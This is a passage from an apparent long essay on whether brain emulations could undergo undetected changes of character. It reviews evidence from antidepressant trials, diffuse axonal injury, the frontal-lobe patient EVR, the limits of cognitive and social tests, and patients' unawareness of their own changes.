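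This counts against a large and lasting moral effect, but it is not a direct replication. According to *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions*, the moral task asks people how guilty, ashamed or annoyed they would feel in cartoon scenes, not whether they would sacrifice someone. In *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers*, Cerit, Schuur and colleagues (2015) gave 47 people either a placebo or 2.8 grams a day of tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin. After six days, tryptophan had no significant overall effect on the ultimatum game, and the difference was in the opposite direction from what they expected.

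Langley and colleagues did find that rewards had less influence on what the escitalopram group chose next. In one of the two tasks that showed this, the difference appeared only in a model fitted to each successive choice, not in the usual measures such as the number of errors. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, probably from the same trial, reports reduced learning from punishment. Many patients on SSRIs complain of blunted feelings, and Langley and colleagues suggest that a weaker response to rewards may be part of the reason.

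### Paroxetine and personality

Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues (2009), in *Personality change during depression treatment*, randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to the SSRI paroxetine (120 people), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60). Before and after treatment, the patients filled in a questionnaire about their own personality, which measured traits including neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distressed) and extraversion.

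Depressed people tend to describe themselves gloomily, so recovery alone could change their answers. Tang and colleagues therefore compared patients whose depression had improved equally. Those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as those on placebo and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. Placebo patients' depression fell by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism fell by only 0.18. The ratios are large partly because the placebo group changed so little. But the difference between the groups was statistically strong, which suggests that paroxetine affects these traits in some way other than by relieving depression.

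Matching patients by improvement is weaker than random assignment, since people who recover on a placebo may differ from those who recover on a drug. NIMH's *effects on personality may be mechanism of antidepressant effectiveness* notes that paroxetine might instead act on some third factor behind both personality and depression. *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* found that the effect on neuroticism remained after controlling for psychological symptoms in more detail, but it appears to use the same patients, so it isn't an independent replication. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, depressed patients on escitalopram became less neurotic and less impulsive within six weeks, but there was no placebo group, so recovery from depression could explain the change.

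Healthy people provide a cleaner test. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* (2012), Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues gave 80 healthy relatives of depressed patients 10 milligrams of escitalopram or a placebo daily for four weeks. They found no significant effect on neuroticism. On one questionnaire, where the standard deviation between people was 21 points, neuroticism fell by 3 points with the drug and rose by 1 with the placebo. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from roughly zero to a fall of 0.4 standard deviations. Agreeableness rose slightly with the drug, but the rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

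Together, the trials make a modest direct effect on personality plausible in depressed patients but do not prove one in healthy people. The trials also used different drugs, paroxetine and escitalopram, and four weeks is a short time for a lasting trait to change.

### The COMT gene

Some researchers have argued that small inherited differences in brain chemistry also affect thinking. They most often cite COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine and is especially important in the prefrontal cortex, which has few other ways to clear it. A common genetic variant replaces one of the enzyme's amino acids, valine, with methionine. According to *Medical Marijuana and Treatment Personalization*, a recent review, the methionine form is about three to four times less active, and people who carry it often seem to use their prefrontal cortex more efficiently.

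The evidence that the COMT Val158Met variant affects cognition is poor. *Antipsychotic medications and cognitive functioning in bipolar disorder* reviews mixed results in patients and healthy people and concludes that the variant has little if any direct association with cognition. Many of the studies are small. *COMT Val158Met Genotype Determines the Direction of Cognitive Effects* (2015) reports an experiment with a COMT-blocking drug in four groups of 16 to 18 people. Tsuchimine, Yasui-Furukori and colleagues (2013) tested 149 healthy people and 118 patients with schizophrenia on a range of skills in *Differential Effects of the Catechol-O-Methyltransferase Val158Met Genotype on the Cognitive Function*.

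With 149 people, a study can reliably detect a variant only if it accounts for at least about 5 percent of the differences in scores. Single common variants usually account for far less than 1 percent, so the striking early results were probably chance findings or overestimates. Geneticists now use samples of many thousands of people to detect such small effects.

If a threefold difference in COMT activity barely affects test scores, the brain may tolerate some chemical variation well, so COMT should not be used as evidence that the mind is sensitive to small chemical differences. But people with the variant have had it since conception, and their brains may have compensated as they grew. A brain cannot compensate in advance for a drug or a sudden error. The studies also measured thinking rather than conduct.

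### Modest averages and ruined savings

Most people remain recognisably themselves on these drugs, which is good evidence that changing one transmitter across the whole brain need not transform a person. In DOMINION, 83 percent of agonist users had none of the four disorders, and healthy volunteers changed little on most tests after three weeks of escitalopram.

However, it may be too reassuring. As with DBS, doctors adjust the treatment if something goes wrong. Impulse control disorders also often escape notice because patients are embarrassed, unaware of the change or don't connect it with their tablets. Patients' accounts often disagree with those of their relatives, and Tang's and Knorr's participants rated their own personalities.

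An average can also hide a large change in a few people. Patients are more likely to develop compulsions on Parkinson's drugs if they are younger, seek novelty, or have a personal or family history of gambling or alcohol problems. One study of newly diagnosed patients starting treatment estimated the heritability of such behaviours at 57 percent. The drugs apparently bring out tendencies that differ between people, so the same chemical shift can lead some patients to gamble until they are bankrupt without changing how others behave.

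The effects of these drugs may also stay within the normal human range. Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *NORMAL HUMAN VARIATION*, point out that citalopram only adjusts a signal that everyone has, and that people naturally differ in serotonin levels. They argue that nobody's present level is likely to be morally ideal, so changing it might be an improvement. This argument is reasonable for medicine, but in an emulation even an improvement would count as an error.

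## Scattered damage to the brain's wiring after head injury

A car crash can damage connections in many parts of the brain at once. Pathologists call this scattered damage to nerve fibres diffuse axonal injury. It is the condition doctors see that most resembles an emulation whose tracing software missed many connections. The resemblance is limited, however, because the damage is uneven and often occurs alongside other injuries.

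### How the fibres fail

Diffuse axonal injury affects axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells. When the head suddenly turns, the soft brain lags behind and twists. According to *Why Most Traumatic Brain Injuries are Not Caused by Linear Acceleration*, rotation deforms brain tissue by shear, in which neighbouring layers slide past each other, while straight-line acceleration mainly changes its pressure. Experiments suggest that neurons begin to malfunction when the tissue stretches by about a fifth.

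The stretch seldom snaps an axon outright. *Microglia dynamics in adolescent traumatic brain injury* describes how calcium floods into the damaged fibre and its microtubules, the tracks the cell uses to move materials, break apart. Transport then stops and material piles up in swellings, where the axon may eventually separate. *Bleeding pattern in the early phase after experimental rotational acceleration* reports that this delayed disconnection takes hours in humans, and the damage can keep developing for weeks.

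Sabina Strich described the condition in 1956 after examining the brains of five patients with severe head injuries. According to *Progress of Research on Diffuse Axonal Injury after Traumatic Brain Injury*, it was not called diffuse axonal injury until 1982. *Diffuse Axonal Injury and Oxidative Stress* describes the three grades that pathologists distinguish.

| Grade | Damage |
|---|---|
| 1 | Scattered damaged axons in the white matter of both hemispheres, the corpus callosum (the bridge between them) and the brainstem |
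| 2 | Scattered damage, plus a distinct lesion in the corpus callosum |
| 3 | Scattered damage, plus distinct lesions in the corpus callosum and the upper brainstem |

A pathologist needs a microscope to confirm the diagnosis. Ordinary scans often look normal because an axon is typically about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, far too thin for a scanner to show. At most, doctors may see a few small bleeds.

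Diffusion tensor imaging, a form of MRI, detects some of the hidden damage by measuring how water moves. In a healthy bundle of fibres, water moves more easily along the fibres than across them. Fractional anisotropy measures this difference on a scale from 0 (equal movement in all directions) to 1 (movement in one direction only), and damage usually lowers it. *Mapping Traumatic Axonal Injury Using Diffusion Tensor Imaging* compared 68 patients, typically about a year after their injury, with 36 healthy people. Some patients had normal conventional scans but clear abnormalities on diffusion imaging, and patients with worse outcomes tended to have lower anisotropy. The method is less reliable where bundles of fibres cross.

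### How scattered the damage is

Diffuse axonal injury is less random than its name suggests. Fibres in parallel bundles and those at the borders between grey and white matter are especially vulnerable. According to the review *Diffuse Axonal Injury*, lesions in the corpus callosum typically lie in its lower part and to one side of the midline. Neighbouring axons undergo much the same stretch, so they probably tend to fail together. An emulation with independent errors would lose connections more evenly.

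A damaged axon is also a bigger loss than a missed synapse, because the neuron can no longer send signals to any of the cells beyond the break. Tracing software has the same effect when it wrongly splits one neuron in two.

Nobody can count the damaged axons in a living patient, so researchers often estimate severity from post-traumatic amnesia, the period after an injury when the patient is confused and does not form continuous memories. In severe diffuse axonal injury, this amnesia may last for weeks, and more than half of these patients die within a month. Studies of survivors of severe injury therefore show the effects a large perturbation can have, even though each broken fibre is tiny.

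### What families in Glasgow reported

The best-known studies of personality after head injury come from Glasgow. McKinlay, Brooks and colleagues interviewed relatives of 55 adults three, six and twelve months after the injury for *The short-term outcome of severe blunt head injury as reported by relatives* (1981). Every patient's post-traumatic amnesia had lasted at least two days. The relatives reported emotional disturbance and poor memory much more often than physical disability.

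*The five year outcome of severe blunt head injury* (Brooks, Campsie and colleagues, 1986) reported on 42 of these patients, whose amnesia had lasted a median of three weeks. The table shows how many of their relatives reported each problem.

| Problem | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Personality change | 60% | 74% |
| Slowness | 65% | 67% |
| Poor memory | 67% | 67% |
| Irritability | 67% | 64% |
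| Tiredness | 69% | 62% |
| Depression | 51% | 57% |
| Threats of violence | 15% | 54% |

The rise in personality change amounts to about six patients. The increase in threats is much larger, and one relative in five said the patient had assaulted them.

The reports got worse between the first and fifth years, although scattered fibre damage is unlikely to worsen much in that time. Brooks and colleagues suggest that relatives may come to blame the injury for any bad behaviour, or lose patience with faults they used to overlook. The patients may also have become angrier as they realised how much they had lost. By the fifth year, 13 patients had been in trouble with the law, but eight of them had also had some legal trouble before their injury.

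In Brooks and McKinlay's *Personality and behavioural change after severe blunt head injury* (1983), the length of the amnesia did not predict personality change in the first year. But all the Glasgow patients had severe injuries, so the amount of damage may still matter across a wider range. *Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury in Shanghai* covers such a range. Among 1,027 people examined for legal purposes, psychiatrists diagnosed a personality disorder in 18.0 percent of those with mild injuries, 38.7 percent of those with moderate ones and 44.2 percent of those with severe ones. The difference between moderate and severe injuries could be due to chance, so severity seems to matter mostly at the lower end of the scale.

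### Rates in later studies

Burns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, reviewed 101 studies and pooled the 17 that gave usable rates. The rate was about 29 percent in the eight studies that counted only diagnosed personality disorders, and adjusting for weaknesses in the studies changed it little. The rate was 68 percent in the nine that used broader definitions, but that figure is much less reliable. It fell to 42.5 percent after a correction for small studies that may have gone unpublished, and rose to 74 percent without one unusual study.

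The broad definitions of personality change include many symptoms that are not changes in character. Seventeen of the 101 studies counted depression, ten counted restlessness, poor sleep or fatigue, and eight counted forgetfulness. A relative who says that a patient's personality has changed may therefore mean that he is cruel to the children or that he falls asleep early in the evening.

The personality change that relatives report usually lasts. In one group of 44 young adults, clinicians judged that 70 percent had changed after two years, and the rate was almost the same after seven. Among 40 patients with very severe injuries, the rate fell from 80 percent at two and a half years to 60 percent after 10 to 15 years. These groups are small, but the results make it unlikely that most of the change is a passing reaction to the accident.

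### Questionnaires before and after the injury

Studies that use standard personality questionnaires generally find smaller or less consistent changes. Most measure the "Big Five" traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Burns and colleagues cite two such studies that found few changes within the first year. The Brain Injury Association of America's *Personality Factors and Injury Severity* summarises earlier research as showing that large personality changes are the exception, even after severe injury.

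Robyn Tate (2003) used the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire to study 28 patients. Their scores for neuroticism, addiction and criminality rose regardless of where the brain was damaged. The last two scales count answers typical of addicts and offenders, so a higher score does not mean that a patient took drugs or broke the law.

Injuries to other parts of the body can produce similar changes in personality ratings. In *Personality change following head injury* (1997), 68 people with head injuries and 28 people with other injuries rated their personality as it was before the accident and six months after it. Both groups reported changes in neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness, and the changes did not differ between the groups. With only 28 controls, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and relatives reported larger changes in extraversion and conscientiousness than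 the head-injured patients did. Even so, the patients' ratings would have been misleading without a comparison group.

In that study, as in most others, participants rated personality before the injury from memory. *Evidence of Big-Five personality changes following acquired brain injury* (2016) avoided this problem by using an Australian household survey that had tested people before they were injured. It compared 114 people who later suffered a brain injury with 1,321 similar people without a disability and 746 with other disabilities. The brain-injured group became less extraverted and less conscientious than the group without a disability. People with other disabilities also became less extraverted, so only the fall in conscientiousness was specific to brain injury.

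This is the best study design in the head injury literature, although the survey covered several kinds of brain injury and the most disabled people may have dropped out. The result is also ambiguous, because conscientiousness includes being organised and reliable. Someone who keeps forgetting appointments may score lower without caring any less about keeping them.

The relatives' reports and the questionnaire results may both be accurate. If some patients become withdrawn and others talk to every stranger, the average extraversion score may not change. General questionnaires also seldom include questions about threats of violence. Burns and colleagues describe a five-year study of 19 severely injured patients in which 69 percent of patients and 80 percent of relatives thought the patient's personality had changed, but patients and relatives agreed on almost none of the traits involved.

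### Linking fibre damage to character

If scattered fibre damage causes these changes, patients with more of it should show larger personality changes. Researchers have tested this best for apathy, but few studies concern ordinary head injuries. The review *A Biopsychosocial Framework for Apathy Following Moderate to Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* includes only four studies of the brain changes behind apathy, and two of those concern penetrating wounds like the Vietnam veterans'.

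Stronger evidence comes from small vessel disease, in which narrowed arteries gradually damage the white matter without a blow to the head. *Apathy in small vessel cerebrovascular disease* reports diffusion imaging of 67 patients. Those with lower anisotropy in several white matter bundles, including the front of the cingulum (which runs beneath the cingulate cortex) and the corpus callosum, were more apathetic. This link remained after the researchers adjusted for the amount of visible damage and the number of small strokes. No bundle was related to depression. In *Differential relationships between apathy and depression with white matter microstructural changes*, Hollocks, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) also found that white matter damage was associated with apathy but not with depression.

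In a sample of 67, a correlation must reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, which is enough to explain about 6 percent of the differences between patients. The threshold is higher when researchers test many places in the brain. The links with apathy were therefore not negligible, but small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

The evidence is weaker for disinhibition and aggression. *Degeneration of core neural tracts for emotional regulation* describes a 51-year-old man who was unconscious for about a month after a car accident. He showed no disinhibition until six and a half years later, when he began to shout with anger. By the eighth year he was violent, swore at his caregiver over small things and often took off his shirt. The title attributes this to degenerating fibres, but he had also bled into the left basal ganglia and was severely depressed, so the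 fibres may not have been the main cause.

### Bruises, temperament and the effects of the accident

A crash that twists the brain can also throw it against the inside of the skull, and the resulting bruises are often on the underside of the frontal lobes and at the tips of the temporal lobes. Damage there can by itself change behavior. *Traumatic Brain Injury and Neuronal Functionality Changes in Sensory Cortex* estimates that 20 to 25 percent of patients have both local and scattered damage. The proportion may well be higher among patients whose personality changes. In case reports collected by Burns and colleagues, all five impulsive patients and all four socially disinhibited ones had frontal lesions. Few studies can therefore attribute a personality change to scattered damage alone.

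Temperament before the injury also matters, because reckless or quarrelsome people are more likely to injure their heads in car crashes and fights. If relatives later remember such a person's old personality too favorably, they may report a change where there was little. The Australian survey largely avoids this error.

The accident can also change people without injuring the brain. *Specificity of Cognitive and Behavioral Complaints in Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* compared people with a mild head injury, post-traumatic stress disorder or both. Relatives reported more apathy and poorer planning in both groups with the stress disorder, but significantly more disinhibition only in people who also had a head injury. After a mild head injury alone, relatives reported no significant change. This is some evidence that a small amount of scattered damage need not alter character.

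Pain, exhaustion and depression can make anyone irritable and withdrawn. Brain injury survivors who advised Burns and colleagues argued that fatigue and depression are an important part of personality change, because tired people see less of their friends and tolerate less stress. But low mood cannot explain everything, because in a group of 47 men followed for five years, anger persisted while anxiety and depression rose and then declined.

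Compensation claims and court cases give some patients and families a reason to exaggerate, which is a particular concern with the Shanghai figures. An emulation would have no compensation claim and need not inherit the pain or grief of an accident, so any change due to these causes would not carry over to it.

### Slower and more forgetful

When head injury changes personality, it usually impairs thinking too. In Glasgow, two thirds of relatives reported slowness and two thirds reported poor memory, nearly as many as reported personality change. *Understanding neurodegeneration after traumatic brain injury* notes that the location and severity of abnormalities on diffusion imaging correlate well with slow thinking, poor memory and difficulty with planning and mental control.

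Caixeta (2007), in *What matters in white matter dementia?*, describes a 26-year-old man who had spent two weeks in a coma after a car crash seven years earlier. He had become impulsive, aggressive and pitiless even towards vulnerable people, and a scan showed damage to the white matter of his right frontal lobe. The changes were not limited to his personality, since he also scored 19 out of 30 on a brief cognitive test, had trouble with memory and attention, and believed that doubles had replaced his parents, brothers and doctor.

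An emulation with many scattered connection errors would therefore probably be slow and forgetful as well as changed in character. The slowness and forgetfulness would give its developers some warning, but they might still underestimate the problem if they treated the slowness as the main fault. Many of the Glasgow relatives said the patient's poor memory had little effect on daily life. Five years after the injury, their strain was related to the patient's disturbed behaviour and emotional changes, but not significantly to his memory problems.

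## Why standard cognitive tests miss changes of character

Cognitive tests detect slowness and forgetfulness after a head injury. But EVR, the accountant who lost his savings and two marriages after his tumour operation, was neither slow nor forgetful, and the psychologists who tested him found almost nothing wrong.

### EVR's scores

Two years after the operation, EVR had a verbal IQ of 120, higher than about 91 percent of people, and a performance IQ of 108, higher than about 70 percent. His memory quotient was 140, which fewer than one person in a hundred reaches. His scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, were all in the normal range.

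Loring and Meador, who report these figures, also give EVR's result on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard test of frontal lobe function. The participant sorts cards showing coloured shapes, and has to work out whether to sort by colour, shape or number when told only "right" or "wrong" after each card. After ten correct sorts in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning. Completing all six rounds takes at least 60 sorts, and EVR needed 70.

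EVR was probably not unusual in this respect. In *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients*, Stuss, Levine and colleagues gave the test to 46 people with single brain lesions, 35 of whom had lesions in the frontal lobes. Those with damage in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, where EVR's was, did no worse than normal on the standard measures.

Because he scored well on these tests, one evaluation concluded that his difficulties were emotional, not neurological, and that psychotherapy could help. Eslinger and Damasio report that others thought he was malingering. Yet he had a large lesion in both frontal lobes. If the tests can miss damage that large, they can also miss a smaller fault in an emulation.

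In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how people ought to behave. *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, by Linquist and Bartol, describes the five tasks. In one, he was asked how he would persuade a friend to watch a different television programme. He suggested taking turns, using another set and, if all else failed, getting rid of the television, and across the task he produced more options than healthy people did. He also thought of more consequences than they did when asked what he would consider if a bank teller gave him too much money. His plans for goals such as making friends in a new neighbourhood contained more relevant steps than normal. In the fourth task he predicted how cartoon scenes would end, and in the fifth he reasoned about moral dilemmas as maturely as most adults.

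So EVR still knew the social rules. But this was one patient, and Linquist and Bartol knew of no attempt to repeat the experiment. His extra ideas may not have been entirely a sign of health. He could spend hours comparing restaurants, and the same habit may have led him to list more options on the test. Because the test gave a point for each option, a high score could reflect either inventiveness or an inability to stop.

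### What the examiner supplies

Eslinger and Damasio thought EVR might have done well in the testing room because the examiner identifies a problem, puts it into words and waits for an answer. In daily life, the relevant facts arrive at different times and through different senses, and he might not have put them together or seen that they required a decision.

Linquist and Bartol develop this idea by dividing a decision into five stages: noticing that one has to decide, generating options, thinking them through, evaluating them, and acting on the choice. Saver and Damasio's tasks mostly exercised the middle three. EVR did well on them, so Linquist and Bartol suspect that his trouble lay in noticing or in acting. This fits Eslinger and Damasio's description of him as lacking spontaneous motivation, so that on waking he did not seem ready even to wash and eat, let alone go to work. During a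 test, the examiner's request could make up for this lack of motivation.

Damasio came to prefer another explanation, that EVR could no longer evaluate his options properly. On this view, healthy people learn to associate options with bodily signals of good or bad, which he called somatic markers, and vmPFC damage breaks the association. As support, Saver and Damasio noted that EVR was reluctant to choose in the moral dilemmas and needed prompting. Linquist and Bartol object that nobody measured his reluctance, and that the 1985 paper had described him answering similar dilemmas without hesitation. One patient cannot settle this dispute, but on either account EVR could list options and consequences well and still manage his own life badly.

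In an experiment published in 1990, Damasio and colleagues showed vmPFC patients evocative pictures, such as car crashes and nudes, and measured the small changes in sweating that such pictures normally cause. The patients had no such response when they looked in silence, but responded much as healthy people did when they described the pictures aloud. The pictures required no decision, so the experiment can't show which stage of EVR's decisions had failed. But it suggests that being asked to do something can restore a reaction that a patient otherwise lacks.

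Surroundings can have a similar effect. Loring and Meador describe two patients of the neurologist François Lhermitte. Both had had tumours removed from the left frontal lobe. Lhermitte brought each patient into a room with a buffet and about 20 people. One, an engineer, helped himself to food and orange juice. The other, who had worked as a domestic servant, unstacked chairs, arranged glasses and offered to serve Lhermitte. Both believed they were acting freely. People this dependent on their surroundings might well behave like model test-takers in a testing room.

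### Knowing, doing and being tempted

In another of EVR's dilemmas, a castaway who had killed his companion for food later asked a psychiatrist to treat his nightmares, and the psychiatrist refused. EVR said that a psychiatrist's duty was to treat the patient, not to judge whether he deserved it. The answer is sensible, but EVR had nothing at stake in giving it. He could presumably also have explained the risk of going into business with a man his firm had dismissed.

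Psychologists distinguish a person's best performance from their typical performance. An intelligence test measures the best a person can do, whereas character is mostly what the person usually does. Someone who can be patient for an hour with a stranger may still shout at his children every evening.

Test sessions also contain little to tempt people. In the bank teller question, EVR only imagined the extra money and could not keep it. Individual tasks are short too. According to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, the psychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess observed that standard tests seldom require people to organise their behaviour for more than a few minutes or to juggle competing tasks. EVR's employers fired him for lateness and disorganisation, which a five-minute task would hardly reveal.

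Examiners also usually compare a score with the population average, which can hide a decline. Someone whose IQ falls from 130 to 115 has lost a good deal but still scores higher than 84 percent of people, and a doctor who sees only the second score will find it reassuring. EVR's scores likewise show that he was able, but they don't rule out a decline.

Developers could avoid this by testing the original person before the scan, but scores vary even when the person has not changed. If a test has a standard deviation of $s$ and a reliability of $r$ (the correlation between its results on two occasions), the difference between two scores from an unchanged person has a standard deviation of

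$$s_d = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

For a test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between two scores is 6.7 points, so a fall of up to 13 points could be chance. Developers could restart the emulation and test it many times under slightly different conditions, which would nearly eliminate its share of the error and reduce the margin to about 9 points. They could not do the same for the original, because the scan destroys the brain. If nobody measured the original's tact or generosity beforehand, there would be no score to compare with the emulation's.

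### Errands in a London street

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Shallice and Burgess tried to bring testing closer to daily life. They studied three patients whose head injuries involved the prefrontal cortex. In the Multiple Errands Test, participants went to a shopping street near a London hospital to run errands, such as buying a brown loaf and finding out what they needed to know to send a postcard, while following a few rules, including spending as little as possible. In the Six Elements Test, they had to divide a limited time among six simple tasks. Each test took 15 to 30 minutes, and participants had to decide for themselves when to move on.

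All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests and typically spent too long on one task. Yet all three had good scores for perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on other tests of frontal lobe function. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation as explanations. They argue that the patients could form an intention but could not revive it later unless something in front of them reminded them of it.

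Three patients are enough to show that people can pass the usual frontal tests and still fail at simple errands, but too few to show how often this happens. Head injuries also tend to cause scattered damage, so damage outside the prefrontal cortex may have contributed to the result.

*Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* cites later evidence that the test predicts problems in everyday life better than conventional tests do. But the test is slow and expensive, requires the consent of local shops, and is hard to run the same way twice.

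Testing an emulation would avoid these practical difficulties, because developers could reset a simulated street exactly. A test of this kind already exists for ordinary people. *The relationship between internet-gaming experience and executive functions measured by virtual environment* describes the Edinburgh Virtual Errands Test, in which participants have eight minutes to complete eight errands in a simulated four-storey building. They must stay out of rooms that are not on the list and do some errands at set times, such as turning on a cinema after five and a half minutes.

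Eight minutes is still short, and the participant has a list of what to do. Errands also test organisation more than kindness or honesty. An emulation might complete all eight errands while being rude to everyone it met, and get full marks unless the examiner also recorded how it treated people.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

In 1994, Antoine Bechara, a researcher working with Damasio, introduced a test meant to simulate the rewards, punishments and uncertainty of real decisions. Players start with $2,000 in play money and take cards from four decks. Two decks usually pay $100 a card but sometimes bring large losses, for an average net loss of $250 per ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card but bring smaller losses, for an average net gain of $250 per ten cards. Over the game's 100 cards, a player who always chose the losing decks would end up about $5,000 behind one who always chose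 the winning decks. Players do not know at the start how the decks differ.

Patients with vmPFC damage made much worse choices than other people and kept taking cards from the bad decks. In a later study, people without vmPFC damage began to sweat slightly before taking a card from a bad deck, but patients with the damage did not. Bechara and Damasio concluded that somatic markers steer healthy people away from bad decks before they can explain why those decks are bad.

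Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004. Bechara had asked players only broad questions about what they knew and felt, so they might not have mentioned a hunch they weren't sure of. Maia and McClelland gave players a detailed questionnaire every ten rounds. Players who were choosing well nearly always knew enough about the decks to justify their choices. If Maia and McClelland are right, players don't need an unconscious warning to succeed, though Bechara's group disputed their conclusion.

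There are other explanations for why patients lose. *Impairment of Social Perception Associated With Lesions of the Prefrontal Cortex* lists several theories of how frontal damage disrupts social conduct, including that patients cannot change their behaviour when the rewards change. A patient who had won $100 several times from the same deck might keep choosing it after the losses started, even if his bodily signals were normal.

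Linquist and Bartol have a more basic objection. The experimenter tells players to take a card, puts all four options in front of them and leaves only profit to consider. Players therefore don't need to notice that a decision is due, think of alternatives or find the motivation to act. The task adds losses and uncertainty to the usual test but still gives players much of the same help.

For checking an emulation, the theory matters less than whether the score reflects how someone behaves. If a person played well and their emulation played badly, developers would have good reason to look further. The same would be true if the emulation played much better than the original, since MJ did well at Manohar's betting game despite his brain damage.

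### Faces, faux pas and early dementia

*Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports a direct test of social understanding. In it, 20 patients with vmPFC damage, nine patients with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy people tried to interpret emotions that others expressed without words. Only the vmPFC patients did worse than the healthy people, but with only nine patients in the second group, the test could have missed a moderate deficit there.

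Faux pas tests are subtler. The participant reads a short story in which someone may say something tactless without realising it, such as criticising a pair of curtains to the woman who has just bought them. The participant then says whether anyone said something they should not have, and why. In 1998, Valerie Stone, Simon Baron-Cohen and Robert Knight found that patients with orbitofrontal damage on both sides often missed the faux pas, although they passed simpler tests of understanding what other people believe. But the examiner's question hints that somebody may have been tactless, and a person who notices tactlessness in a story may still be tactless in everyday life.

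Doctors have combined several of these tests to detect early bvFTD. In 2009, Teresa Torralva and colleagues reported that some patients matched healthy people on a conventional battery but did worse than them on one that included faux pas stories, the gambling task and everyday tasks. *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients* describes one of the everyday tasks, the Hotel Task, in which participants have 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as making up guests' bills, sorting coins and proofreading a brochure. They must also remember to press a button at two set times to open and close the hotel's garage.

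Such results compare groups, but a developer would need to judge a single emulation. Suppose patients score one standard deviation below healthy people on average, which is a large difference, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. If the pass mark is set so that 95 percent of healthy people pass (the test's specificity), only 26 percent of patients will fail (its sensitivity).

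Even a much better test would raise many false alarms if faults were rare. Suppose a test had the 90 percent sensitivity and 85 percent specificity that Urso and colleagues found for probable bvFTD, and developers gave it to 1,000 emulations, of which 50 had a serious fault of character. The test would flag 45 of the faulty emulations, miss the other five, and flag about 143 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged emulations would be faulty. Nobody knows how common such faults would be, but if they were this rare, a test seems better suited to choosing which emulations to observe for longer than to certifying them.

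### The battery proposed for emulations

The table lists some of the tests that Linssen and Koene propose for emulations, alongside patients who did well on such tests after their conduct changed.

| Proposed test | What it requires | Who could do well |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Finding a rule, then dropping it when it stops working | EVR, who completed all six rounds in 70 sorts |
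| Tower of London, Stroop test | Planning a series of moves; naming the colour of the ink while ignoring the word | Some bvFTD patients: 14 of 110 in Sydney had no measurable deficit in planning, memory or spatial skill |
| Memory tests | Remembering figures, letters or sounds after a delay | EVR; 41 of the 110 Sydney patients |
| Language tests | Describing pictures, retelling stories, finding words | Shallice and Burgess's three patients |
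| Mazes, mental rotation | Spatial skill | Patrick, when neurologists diagnosed his bvFTD |
| Tests of professional knowledge | Expertise in the person's own field | EVR, who could still discuss finance with above-average understanding |

The Sydney patients were years into the disease, and a larger proportion could probably pass nearer its start. Planning and memory tests are still useful because they would detect many patients with bvFTD and many with scattered damage from a head injury. But an emulation with a fault like EVR's could pass most of the battery.

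Linssen and Koene say little about social conduct. They mention tests of social cognition, of understanding other people's minds and of prosocial behaviour in a single sentence, without naming any. They name two questionnaires on mystical and spiritual experience, which might detect a new religious enthusiasm. They also include the Behavior Rating Inventory of Executive Function, a questionnaire about how well people regulate and organise their behaviour. This is probably the item most likely to expose a fault like EVR's, if someone who knows the person fills it in, because patients often judge their own conduct poorly.

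Linssen and Koene offer tests such as card sorting as illustrations rather than a finished battery, and they state that even a comprehensive battery is "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion" of fidelity. They also require that a test predict real-world outcomes, and by that standard good card sorting is weak evidence of sound character. Such tests miss changes of character partly because they are meant to measure skills. The paper's abstract proposes testing emulations on a "comprehensive repertoire of skills", but kindness and restraint are not only skills, because a person may still be able to keep a promise and no longer care to.

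They also suggest comparing versions of an emulation that differ only in technical settings, such as the length of the time step. This could help to separate real faults from the shift in personality scores that they expect uploading itself to cause. If one version became callous and another did not, the experience of uploading would be an unlikely cause, because both had gone through it. But if every version became callous, developers would still not know why, because all of them would also share any errors in the original scan.

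## Patients who do not notice their own change

Some patients who do well on cognitive tests notice that they have become colder or more reckless, but others sincerely say they are the same as ever while their families find them greatly changed. MJ, who won more than anyone else at the betting game, wondered after his outbursts of rage why his partner was upset. A faulty emulation might also sincerely but wrongly say that it is the same as ever.

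### Unawareness, indifference and denial

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own deficit or change, caused by the brain disorder itself. Joseph Babinski, a French neurologist, introduced the word in 1914 for patients who did not realise that one side of their body was paralysed. According to *The neurological implications of metacognition*, this unawareness occurs in 10 to 18 percent of people who are weak on one side soon after a stroke. Unawareness of a change in character is harder to establish than unawareness of paralysis, because a doctor can show that an arm does not move, but a man whose wife says he has become cold may reasonably disagree.

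Other patients know about a change but do not mind it, a condition neurologists call anosodiaphoria. *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* describes people with early bvFTD who give brief, shallow accounts of their symptoms. They may stay indifferent even when a doctor tells them how their behaviour has affected their families.

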